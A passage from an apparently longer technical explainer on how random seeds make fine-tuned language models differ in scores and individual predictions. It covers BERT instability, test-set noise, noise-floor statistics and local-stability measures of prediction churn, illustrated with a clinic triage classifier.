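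Persistent errors don't always reflect a fixed false belief. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) repeatedly tested gpt-4.1, with different prompts and experimenters, on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The model was confidently wrong in every repetition on 28% of the questions. But some of the questions seemed ambiguous or mislabelled, and the majority-vote answer stayed the same in only 56% of cases when the options were shuffled. Resampling with the options in a fixed order can't reveal this instability.

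These results show that one set of weights can produce the same mistake repeatedly. Huang and colleagues never varied the training seed, so the results don't show whether a model trained with another seed would make it too. Earlier evidence is mixed. McCoy's models, fine-tuned with different seeds, shared nearly all their errors on passive sentences but differed widely on sentences with the subject and object swapped.

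A direct test would collect confident errors that persist when the model is resampled, then ask models trained with other seeds the same questions. It should vary the pretraining seed and the post-training seed separately, because they may well give different results. Huang's team found that when pretrained models don't know a fact, they usually spread their probability over several candidate answers, and that post-training then raises one wrong candidate to near certainty. If the pretrained weights largely determine which candidate that is, assistants built from the same pretrained model will tend to give the same false answers, and only a model with separate pretraining is likely to disagree.

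## Why repeated fine-tuning runs give different results

Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model can share many errors and still get very different scores. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 625 times on RTE, a small task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They changed only the seeds between runs. The best run reached 77.3% accuracy, but many others ended near 53%, the score for always giving the more common answer.

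Fine-tuning instability is the variation in results between repeated fine-tuning runs. It has at least three possible causes, and only one of them, a lack of task data, relates directly to missing knowledge about the task.

| Cause | What a developer would see | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed optimization | Some runs never fit the training data | Different training settings |
| Too little task data | Every run fits the training data, but the runs differ on new inputs | More examples of the right kind |
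| Test noise | Runs that do well on half of the test set are only average on the other half | A larger test set |

### Where the randomness comes from

A fine-tuning run has other sources of randomness besides the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples. Dropout, a common guard against overfitting, switches off randomly chosen units in the network at each step. The fastest routines on graphics processors also add some randomness, because they don't always return exactly the same number for the same input. Setting a seed doesn't prevent this, so a developer who wants to avoid it has to switch to slower routines.

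Dodge and colleagues separated the effects of the new layer's starting weights and the data order by combining 25 sets of starting weights with 25 data orders on each of three small tasks. The new layer held only 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights, yet its starting values affected the scores about as much as the data order did. Holding either one fixed reduced the standard deviation of the scores by only 3% to 11%. Some starting weights did better than others across tasks. One set ranked first on two of the four tasks in the study, second on another and third on the last.

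Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, suggest why removing one source of randomness helps so little. They trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source, varying only that source. The standard deviation of accuracy was always between 0.21 and 0.26 percentage points, whether they varied the starting weights, the data order, the hardware routines or everything at once. They then changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After three passes through the data, the altered network's accuracy was 41% and the original's was 31%. Both reached about 90% by the end of training, but repeated runs with such tiny changes varied nearly as much as runs with entirely different starting weights.

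So differences between runs seem to grow during training until the runs are about equally far apart, whatever the size of the initial difference. These networks started from random weights, not pretrained ones, but the pattern fits Dodge's results for BERT. If even small differences grow this way, recording the seed may not be enough to reproduce a run.

### Runs that fail to train

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) examined the fine-tuning runs that did no better than always giving the most common answer. In these runs, the training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss of a model that gives two answers equal probability, so the models hadn't learned even their training examples.

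They traced the failures to vanishing gradients. A gradient tells the optimizer how to change each weight. In the failed runs, the gradients in the lower layers became tiny, so only the top layers kept changing much. Part of the reason was a detail of BERT's original recipe. Its optimizer, Adam, divides each step by a running average that starts at zero and is too small at first. The standard version compensates by multiplying step t by

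$$\frac{\sqrt{1-0.999^t}}{1-0.9^t} ,$$

but the BERT recipe left this out. The factor is 0.32 at step 1, 0.15 at step 10, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000. Without it, the tenth step is more than six times too large. Fine-tuning on RTE lasted only about 470 steps, so the omission affected the whole run.

Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of three. The table compares the two recipes, with 25 seeds for each. The tasks use different measures, but a higher score is always better.

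| Task | Standard deviation, old → new | Mean, old → new | Best run, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 4.5 → 2.7 | 50.9 → 67.3 | 67.5 → 71.1 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 3.9 → 0.8 | 84.0 → 90.3 | 91.2 → 91.7 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 25.6 → 1.8 | 45.6 → 62.1 | 64.6 → 65.3 |

No training examples were added, and the best run on MRPC and CoLA hardly improved, so the pretrained model and the data were already good enough for a high score. Most of the instability on these two tasks came from the fine-tuning recipe.

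A low standard deviation doesn't prove that the models learned the task either. The old recipe's mean accuracy on RTE was below the 53% that a constant answer would get, so many of its runs must have failed. If every run had failed in the same way, the standard deviation would have been zero.

### Noise from the test set

Even runs of equal quality get different scores on a finite test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Accuracy differed by more than a percentage point between some runs. But the quarter of runs that scored highest on one half of the test images beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other half, so their high scores on the first half were mostly luck.

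The reason is that each run gets a somewhat different set of borderline images wrong, almost as if it tossed a separate coin for each. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get example i wrong. If errors on different examples are independent, the variance of accuracy on n examples is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i) .$$

With two classes, a random pair of runs disagrees on example i with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). If D is the average share of examples on which two runs disagree, the variance due to test noise is therefore

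$$\frac{D}{2n} .$$

Jordan proves a version that uses the error rate instead of D, for runs whose votes are calibrated in the sense Jiang and colleagues described. Subtracting the test noise from the observed variance gives an estimate of how much the runs really differ in quality.

Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC and made this correction.

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy | Real share of the variance |
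|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

When someone fine-tunes BERT-base many times, the best run stands out mostly by chance. BERT-large runs do differ in quality, so it makes sense to repeat the training and keep the best one.

This test noise is usually smaller than the margin of error that papers report for a benchmark, because that margin also covers the chance of drawing unusually easy or hard questions. When all runs answer the same questions, an unusually easy or hard set affects them in much the same way.

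### Does instability show missing knowledge?

Fine-tuning BERT on a small dataset seems to be unstable mostly because the model trains for too few steps, though researchers often blamed the size of the dataset itself. Mosbach and colleagues cut three tasks to 1,000 training examples each. With the usual three passes through the data, which now meant fewer training steps, many more runs failed. When they trained for as many steps as on the full datasets, the variation between runs returned almost to its original level, and only one run failed across the three tasks. Accuracy was still lower on all three than with the full datasets.

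Jordan found the opposite mismatch in image classifiers, where two training setups produced equally accurate models but very different variance between runs. Removing 80% of the training data lowered mean accuracy to about 87.5%, and so did keeping all the data but training without random image augmentation. The variance between runs was 3.5 times as high without augmentation as with the smaller dataset.

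Mosbach and colleagues conclude that dataset size is "orthogonal" to stability. That seems too strong, because they compared only overall scores. Training on a small fraction of the data might make runs disagree more on individual inputs without changing the spread of their accuracies.

Too little data can make runs differ, as it did for the tiny triage model, whose training messages included no cases of chest pain without sweating. Every run fitted those messages perfectly, so the disagreement came from the missing data, not from failed optimization.

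There is also some evidence that runs vary more on unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet and estimated that their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 points on a collection of sketches. Jordan doesn't know why. The accuracy of D'Amour's image classifiers hardly varied on ObjectNet, so the rise isn't always large enough to notice.

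A developer who suspects a lack of data should first rule out failed runs and subtract the test noise, then add examples while keeping the number of training steps the same. If the remaining variation between runs falls, a lack of data was probably part of the cause.

### From scores to embeddings

The standard deviation of the scores can miss large differences between models. If one model gets the first half of a test right and another gets the second half right, both score 50% and the standard deviation is zero. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023) compared standard deviation with six finer measures.

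Three of these use the models' predictions. Pairwise disagreement is the D in the formula for test noise. Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance, like Cohen's kappa, but works for any number of models. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares probabilities, and for two models it equals the mutual information of their ensemble.

The other three compare embeddings. One of them, based on centered kernel alignment (CKA), takes the embeddings X and Y that two models give to the same inputs, with one row per input and the mean subtracted, and computes

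$$d = 1 - \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y \rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X \rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y \rVert} ,$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose each model embeds four messages as single numbers. If one gives (1, 1, −1, −1) and the other gives (−2, −2, 2, 2), d is 0, because both separate the same messages. If the other gives (1, −1, 1, −1), d is 1. The Procrustes distance rotates one set of embeddings to fit the other as closely as possible, and SVCCA looks for the directions in which the two sets correlate most.

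Du and Nguyen used failed runs to check their measures of embedding similarity. The lower layers of a failed model barely change from their pretrained state, so embeddings should be more similar among failed models than among successful ones. CKA and Procrustes showed this difference, but SVCCA did not show it in the lower layers, so Du and Nguyen dropped SVCCA from later tests. The results also show that similar embeddings can mean that the models failed to learn the task.

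They then fine-tuned BERT ten times with a standard recipe and ten times with each of four methods meant to stabilize fine-tuning. The last column of the table is D/(2n), calculated from their disagreement figures for RTE with n at about 139 test examples. This calculation is not from their study.

| Method | MRPC, standard deviation | MRPC, pairs disagree | RTE, standard deviation | RTE, pairs disagree | RTE, standard deviation expected from test noise |
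|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 1.2 | 9.1% | 1.8 | 13.8% | 2.2 |
| Mixout (randomly restores pretrained weights) | 0.7 | 8.8% | 3.2 | 15.4% | 2.4 |
| Smaller steps in lower layers | 1.3 | 8.2% | 2.8 | 13.7% | 2.2 |
| New random weights in top layers | 0.8 | 7.1% | 1.4 | 10.0% | 1.9 |
| Pull toward pretrained weights | 1.2 | 8.7% | 5.6 | 17.9% | 2.5 |

On MRPC, Mixout has the lowest standard deviation but the second-highest disagreement, while taking smaller steps in the lower layers gives the highest standard deviation but the second-lowest disagreement. On RTE, where some methods were much less stable, the two measures rank the methods almost identically.

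Du and Nguyen found that, in general, the measures disagree most when the models are fairly stable. The correlation between the standard deviation of the scores and how well the measures agreed was 0.73 for BERT and 0.65 for a similar model, RoBERTa. Their explanation is that any measure can detect large differences between models, but only the finer ones can detect small differences.

Test noise may be another reason. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and on RTE only the method that pulls weights toward their pretrained values has one clearly above what test noise alone would produce. When the real differences are small, ranking methods by the standard deviation of their scores may just reflect luck. Du and Nguyen suggest starting with the standard deviation and adding finer measures when it is low, and test noise is another good reason to do so.

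### Instability in recent studies

Some fine-tuning runs still fail badly. *Persuasion Index* (2026) describes fine-tuning RoBERTa with ten seeds on two datasets. On one, accuracy averaged 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. On the other, one run failed to identify any of the positive examples.

Bad labels can have similar effects. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested three extra seeds for the language model Llama-2 with 40% of the training labels flipped. One model performed no worse, one lost 11% and one collapsed entirely. All three were trained on the same flawed data, so the difference in their scores can't measure how much they learned from it.

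Results can also vary between fine-tuning runs in larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing training datasets before they repeated one run with new seeds.

| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Median length of reasoning |
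|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 words |

The scores span 7.7 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate the sampling error for a benchmark of this size at ±3.4 points and the variation between training runs at about twice that. Papers that give only the sampling error therefore leave out the larger source of uncertainty. The new runs invalidated five conclusions that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already written down.

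The weak run often left out the final line that the scoring program looks for, and it did especially badly on logic, so the problem doesn't look like missing knowledge. In one comparison, a new seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, without affecting its results on the other two answers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to a shift from answering "true" to answering "unknown" rather than a change in ability. All three models in the table reasoned in Greek, which was the purpose of the fine-tuning.

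Seeds also affect safety test results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the scores of a Llama model with about one billion weights ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 when only the seed changed.

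Some of that range comes from randomness in generating the answers, since Fraser's team also got noticeably different scores when they tested a single model five times. But if chance on each request were the only cause, five scores near 0.78 would typically span less than 5 points, not 9. Fine-tuning made the open models more harmful in every case, so the main finding didn't depend on the seed. But a comparison between two safety methods based on one run each could easily rank them in the wrong order.

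Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked how much of a model's behaviour comes from the fine-tuning seed and how much from pretraining. They tested 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer toward it. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data as well as their own, with three seeds each.

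The strength of the biases varied moderately between seeds, slightly more than scores on a knowledge test did. But models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028. Pretraining therefore explains more of the variation in biases than the instruction data does, but both scores are low, so much of it remains unexplained. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so their training text may not be the only reason their biases differ. Llama 2 and Mistral models showed the same pattern.

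Repeated fine-tuning is a poor way to assess what a model got from pretraining, because a bias that every copy inherits doesn't add to the variation between runs.

### Estimating a noise floor

A noise floor is the amount by which results differ when a developer changes nothing but the seed. Suppose a clinic's classifier sorts messages into "urgent" and "not urgent". The developer fine-tunes it with five seeds, and the models score 70%, 71%, 72%, 73% and 74% on the same 300 messages. The mean is 72%, and the variance is

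$$\frac{(-2)^2+(-1)^2+0^2+1^2+2^2}{4} = 2.5 ,$$

which gives a standard deviation of 1.58 points. A new recipe, run once, scores 75%. For a single new run to differ from the mean of the five old ones at the usual 5% level, the gap must exceed

$$2.78\,\sqrt{2.5\left(1+\tfrac15\right)} \approx 4.8 \text{ points},$$

where 2.78 comes from the t-distribution and allows for having only five runs. The gap of 3 points is within the noise. If the developer runs the new recipe five times and it averages 75% with the same variance, the threshold falls to

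$$2.31\,\sqrt{2.5\left(\tfrac15+\tfrac15\right)} \approx 2.3 \text{ points},$$

and the improvement is real, at least on these 300 messages.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for planning such comparisons. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ when runs have a standard deviation of σ, each recipe needs about

$$2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. The clinic would need six per recipe to detect 3 points. With their own σ of 4.4 points, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed 11 to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and 40 for one of 3.2 points. They couldn't afford either.

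Larger effects take fewer runs to distinguish from random variation between runs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning procedure five times, each with a new random sample of documents. The measured rates varied little compared with the effects it reported elsewhere, which were typically 0.3 to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. It repeated only one setting, so the variation between runs could be larger in others.

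The clinic's developer can also estimate how much of the variation between runs is test noise. If pairs of the original five models disagree on 12% of the messages, test noise accounts for a variance of 0.12/600, or 2.0 squared percentage points. That leaves only 0.5 of the total 2.5 for real differences in quality. Testing on 3,000 messages would reduce the variance from test noise to 0.2 and the overall standard deviation to about 0.8 points. This split is very uncertain with only five runs, because the true standard deviation between runs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.5 points.

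The developer should check the training loss of every run before calculating any of this. If the weakest of the five models had failed to train and scored 50%, the standard deviation would have been 10.1 points instead of 1.58. In that case, the developer should fix the training settings rather than collect more messages.

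## Individual inputs whose predictions change between fine-tuned models

The clinic's developer can measure how much test scores vary between fine-tuning runs, but that doesn't show which patients would get a different answer from a different run.

If two triage models each sort messages into "urgent" and "not urgent" with 90% accuracy, they can agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of the messages, depending on how much their errors overlap.

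*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that the share of inputs on which two models disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Many predictions can change even when the new model is more accurate. In an example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), replacing a model that has 90% accuracy with one that has 91% can change from 1% to 19% of the predictions.

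### Consistency and correct-consistency

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, compared the spread of scores with the stability of individual predictions. They define consistency as the share of inputs on which two models give the same prediction, and correct-consistency as the share on which both are right:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i^A = y_i^B] , \qquad C_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_i^A = y_i^B = r_i] .$$

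Here y_i^A and y_i^B are the predictions of models A and B for input i, r_i is the correct label, and 𝟙 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The two triage models have a consistency of 100% and a correct-consistency of 90% if they make identical errors. If their errors never overlap, both measures are 80%.

With two classes, exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. If both have accuracy a, then

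$$C_{\text{correct}} = a - \frac{1-C}{2} ,$$

so correct-consistency adds nothing to accuracy and consistency in this case. It can add something when there are more classes.

Zhou's team fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on 13 tasks from the GLUE and SuperGLUE benchmarks. They used five seeds per task and averaged the consistency over all ten pairs of models. The table shows eight of these tasks. Its last column, which is not from their study, applies the earlier formula for test noise, D/(2n), to their figures.

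| Task | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Consistency | Standard deviation expected from test noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 92.0% | 0.07 | 96.0% | 0.07 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 94.5% | 0.16 | 96.8% | 0.17 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 90.3% | 0.93 | 92.2% | 0.98 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.1% | 0.24 | 94.8% | 0.37 |
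| RTE, GLUE version | 84.0% | 0.47 | 92.8% | 1.14 |
| WiC (does a word keep its meaning?) | 68.4% | 2.83 | 79.1% | 0.93 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 79.0% | 12.21 | 76.2% | 0.50 |
| RTE, SuperGLUE version | 69.6% | 18.22 | 71.8% | 1.68 |

On QQP, the standard deviation of the scores is equivalent to fewer than 30 of the 40,430 test examples, yet two models typically disagree on about 1,600. Switching between them corrects about 800 errors and introduces about 800 new ones, so the score barely changes. In the first three rows, the scores vary about as much as they would if each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model.

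The last two rows probably reflect failed runs. On both tasks, the share of positive examples the models found had a standard deviation of about 38 points, which suggests some runs nearly always gave the same answer. The two versions of RTE have almost the same number of training examples, but the team used twice the learning rate for the SuperGLUE version. The low consistency on that version is therefore weak evidence about which inputs are difficult.

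The correct-consistency of 52.33% that Zhou and colleagues report on MRPC can't be right, though they conclude from it that consistent predictions aren't always accurate. Their models have an average accuracy of 90.34%, so two of them must both be right on at least 80.68% of the inputs, on average, and the formula gives 86.4%.

Tasks with more training data also tended to have higher consistency, with a correlation of 0.41, but with only 13 tasks, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

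### Fine-tuning multiplicity

Failed runs make it hard to tell which inputs are uncertain, so it helps to exclude them. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, study only models of similar accuracy. They choose a reference model f₀ and keep every fine-tuned model whose error rate is at most δ higher:

$$\mathcal{F}_\delta = \{ f : \text{err}(f) \le \text{err}(f_0) + \delta \} .$$

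They set δ to 2 percentage points. Fine-tuning multiplicity occurs when models in this set give conflicting predictions for the same input. Statisticians call such a set of good models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

A common measure of multiplicity is arbitrariness, the share of inputs on which at least two models in the set give different predictions. This share depends on the number of models trained. If 10% of all possible runs would classify a message differently from the rest, the chance of seeing a disagreement is 41% with five runs and 99% with 40.

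Arbitrariness can be much higher than pairwise disagreement because it counts every input on which at least two models conflict. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a classifier for toxic text 40 times with different seeds and kept the 35 best-performing models. At least two of these models conflicted on 34% of the texts, but the average pair disagreed on 8.3%.

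A developer may not need dozens of models to estimate how widespread the problem is. On tabular employment data, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set gave good estimates, as long as its models varied in both training data and parameters.

Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned the language models T0 and FLAN-T5 to classify rows of tables, which they first turned into sentences such as "The age is 42." They used six datasets:

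- Adult: does a person earn more than $50,000 a year?
- German Credit: is a borrower a good credit risk?
- Diabetes: does a patient have diabetes?
- Bank: will a customer open a term deposit?
- Heart: does a patient have coronary artery disease?
- Car: what condition is a car in?

For each dataset, they trained 40 models with different seeds on 64, 128 or 512 examples. They tested FLAN-T5 on the first four datasets, where between 9% and 36% of the inputs received conflicting predictions.

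More training data didn't reliably reduce conflicting predictions. On German Credit, FLAN-T5's arbitrariness rose from 18.5% with 64 examples to 35.5% with 512, although its average accuracy improved from 64.9% to 69.4%. Training on more examples also took more steps, so the models trained on fewer examples may have agreed more because they had moved less from their shared starting point.

### Estimating stability from a single model

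Training 40 models takes a lot of compute, so Hamman's team looked for a way to predict conflicts between models from a single one. The idea came from a test on simple two-dimensional data, where each fine-tuned language model had small, irregular patches of wrong predictions, even in regions where it should have been confident. The patches moved when the seed changed, so a patch near an input in one model might cover that input in another.

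Their measure, local stability, takes four steps:

1. Compute the input's embedding x and the model's probability f(x) for the class it predicts.
2. Sample k points x₁ to x_k from a small neighbourhood of radius σ around x.
3. Run the model on each point to get its probability for the same class.
4. Take the average of these probabilities and subtract their average difference from f(x):

$$S_{k,\sigma}(x,f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} |f(x)-f(x_i)| .$$

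Suppose the triage model is 90% confident about two messages, and we sample four points around each.

| Message | Probabilities at the four points | Average | Average difference from 0.90 | Local stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.88, 0.92, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.90, 0.50, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The model's confidence is the same for both, but only B lies close to a region where the prediction changes.

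The formula can be simplified. A point where the probability is higher than f(x) contributes exactly f(x), and a point where it is lower subtracts the drop twice. So

$$S_{k,\sigma}(x,f) = f(x) - \frac{2}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\bigl(0,\; f(x)-f(x_i)\bigr) ,$$

and local stability can never exceed the model's confidence.

Local stability depends on how the model's output changes when an embedding moves slightly. It differs from density, which depends on how many reference examples surround the embedding. The electronic component at 500 °C has low density, but its local stability could be high if the model predicts failure throughout that region. The vague headache message has high density and low local stability.

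### What the guarantee covers

Hamman's team prove a lower bound on the prediction of a "target" model f̄, which represents the average of the possible fine-tuned models. They make three assumptions:

- At each input, the fine-tuned models' predictions average out to f̄'s prediction.
- Near x, each fine-tuned model differs from f̄ by at most α on average, and its slope differs by at most t on average.
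- The models are smooth, with curvature of at most L.

Then, for any ε larger than ε′ = 2(α + tσ) plus a term of order Lσ²,

$$\Pr\bigl(\bar f(x) \ge S_{k,\sigma}(x,F) - \varepsilon\bigr) \;\ge\; 1 - e^{-k\varepsilon^2/32} ,$$

where F is a randomly chosen fine-tuned model.

The proof starts from the fact that f̄'s confidence is at least as high as its local stability. The assumptions keep F's expected stability close to that of f̄. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average over k random points is likely to fall from its expected value.

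With a local stability of 0.8 and ε = 0.3, the theorem's lower bound on the probability that f̄ gives the predicted class is 50%. But with the team's 30 samples, the theorem guarantees that this bound holds with a probability of only 8%. Raising that to 95% would take about 1,065 samples. Even at ε = 1, where the lower bound falls to −0.2, the guaranteed probability with 30 samples is only 61%. The bounds may hold with much higher probability, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

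The bound also applies to the average model, f̄, not to every new run. If f̄ gives a class a probability of 55%, many individual runs could still choose the other class. A low score doesn't guarantee that the prediction will change or that it will stay the same.

The guarantee depends mainly on the second assumption. Suppose half of all runs give "self-care" a probability of 90% and the other half give it 10%, both for the message and for every input near it. Each model's local stability is 0.9 for its own prediction, although switching models would often reverse the answer. Here α is 0.4, so ε has to be larger than 0.8, and the theorem shows almost nothing about f̄. A developer with one model can't detect this, because α depends on the other models. Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can't be computed directly.

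### How well local stability predicts conflicts

The team compared local stability with two baselines, the model's probability for a class and a dropout method that makes several predictions with randomly chosen weights switched off. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of inputs matched their ranking by disagreement among the models retrained on 128 examples (1 is a perfect match).

| Model and dataset | Probability | Dropout | Local stability |
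|---|---|---|---|
| T0, Adult | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| T0, German Credit | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| T0, Diabetes | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| T0, Bank | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| T0, Heart | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| T0, Car | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| FLAN-T5, Adult | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| FLAN-T5, German Credit | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| FLAN-T5, Diabetes | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| FLAN-T5, Bank | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

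Local stability usually did best, but for T0 on Car with 512 examples, it scored 0.59, while probability scored 0.94 and dropout 0.96. Its performance also depends on the radius. On Diabetes, making the radius ten times larger reduced the correlation from 0.95 to 0.33.

Training and running 100 models on Adult took about nine hours, whereas training one model and computing local stability took 24 minutes. However, computing local stability requires access to the embeddings, which rules out many commercial models.

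The comparison with probability may be unfair. On a set of hospital records, the paper reports that 22% of predictions had a probability below 0.75 but a local stability of at least 0.75. This is impossible if both numbers refer to the same class, because local stability can't exceed the probability f(x). If the probability baseline used a fixed class and local stability used the predicted class, the baseline would give low scores to confident predictions of the other class and look worse than it is.

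In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) retested local stability on fine-tuned BERT models. Local stability correlated moderately with disagreement between the models on MRPC and much more weakly on SST-2, a set of movie reviews. Some predictions on which nearly all the models agreed had local stability scores close to 0.

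This test may have been unfair in the opposite direction. In a two-class task, the predicted class has a probability of at least 50%, so a prediction that hardly changes at nearby points should score about 0.5 or more. Scores near 0 suggest that Banerjee's team computed the measure for a fixed class, which would give a confident and stable "negative" a low score.

Their own measure avoids the problem by using the distance from 50%, which is the same for both classes. For an ensemble of M models with average prediction f̄_M, it is

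$$c(x) = \left|\bar f_M(x) - \tfrac12\right| \;-\; \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{m=1}^{M} |f_m(x)-f_m(x_i)| .$$

The correlation with disagreement improved most when the ensemble grew from one model to five. The team also sent low-scoring predictions to a human reviewer. On MRPC, about 40% of the errors did not reach the reviewer with one model, 25% with three and 15% with 100, although more correct predictions also went to the reviewer with the larger ensembles. The errors that still went unreviewed include those that the models share.

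### Four reasons why a prediction flips

A low local stability doesn't explain why a prediction is fragile. Four invented messages illustrate the main possibilities.

- **Unfamiliar input.** The message is about a new drug that the training data don't mention.
- **Ambiguous label.** The message is the vague headache complaint, which clinicians themselves would classify differently.
- **Nearby decision boundary.** The clinic wants to see anyone who has had a fever for more than three days, and the patient has had one for three days and four hours. The right answer is clear, but each model puts the cutoff in a slightly different place.
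- **Conflicting training labels.** The message describes jaw pain and sweating. One labeller correctly marked similar messages as emergencies and another carelessly marked them as self-care.

| Cause | Clinicians who relabel the message | Similar training messages | What should stop the flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | Agree | Few or none | Adding labelled examples about the drug |
| Ambiguous label | Split | Split labels that are all defensible | Asking the patient for more information |
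| Nearby decision boundary | Agree | Correct labels on both sides | Changing the duration of the fever |
| Conflicting training labels | Agree | Some wrong labels | Correcting those labels and retraining |

Relabelling the affected inputs is the natural first check for ambiguity because it requires no more model training. Gomez and colleagues ran a version of this check on texts that several people had already labelled. Their models disagreed more often on texts on which the annotators had also disagreed. But the models also disagreed on some texts with unanimous labels, so ambiguity explains only some of the changes in prediction.

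The check needs enough readers to avoid classing an ambiguous message as clear. If 70% of all clinicians would call a message urgent, three chosen at random will still all give the same answer 37% of the time.

If the readers agree, the developer can inspect the training messages closest to the one that flipped. Wrong labels among them suggest the fourth cause. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) propose correcting outliers, which they define as examples whose labels none of the good models can predict. They argue that these labels can make predictions vary for nearby inputs and that correcting them can reduce the variation. A person should check each correction, because an outlier may be a rare case with the right label.

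The developer can test for a nearby boundary by editing the message. If every model chooses self-care for a fever of one day and a visit for a fever of six days, the models have learned the rule and differ only on the cutoff. Predictions for the message about the new drug would probably still differ between models after edits that keep the drug's name.

Adding data is the most direct test for missing knowledge. The developer could add 30 labelled messages about the drug, retrain with several seeds for the same number of steps, and compare the results with those from adding 30 unrelated messages. If only the drug messages reduce the flips, the models probably lacked data on the drug. But extra examples can also reduce flips by clarifying the boundary between classes or outweighing wrong labels, so it makes sense to do the other checks first.

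Unfamiliarity may contribute to flips, but the evidence is indirect. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared language models pretrained with different seeds and found that their predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent tokens than for rare ones. But rare tokens may differ from frequent ones in other ways, so this doesn't show that adding examples would remove the disagreement.

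Some flips appear only when the training data change. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small networks on random resamples of nine chemistry datasets. Two networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, but they disagreed on 8% to 22% of the molecules. Averaging five networks trained on the same resample with different seeds didn't reliably reduce flips between resamples, but averaging five networks trained on different resamples reduced them by 40% to 54%.

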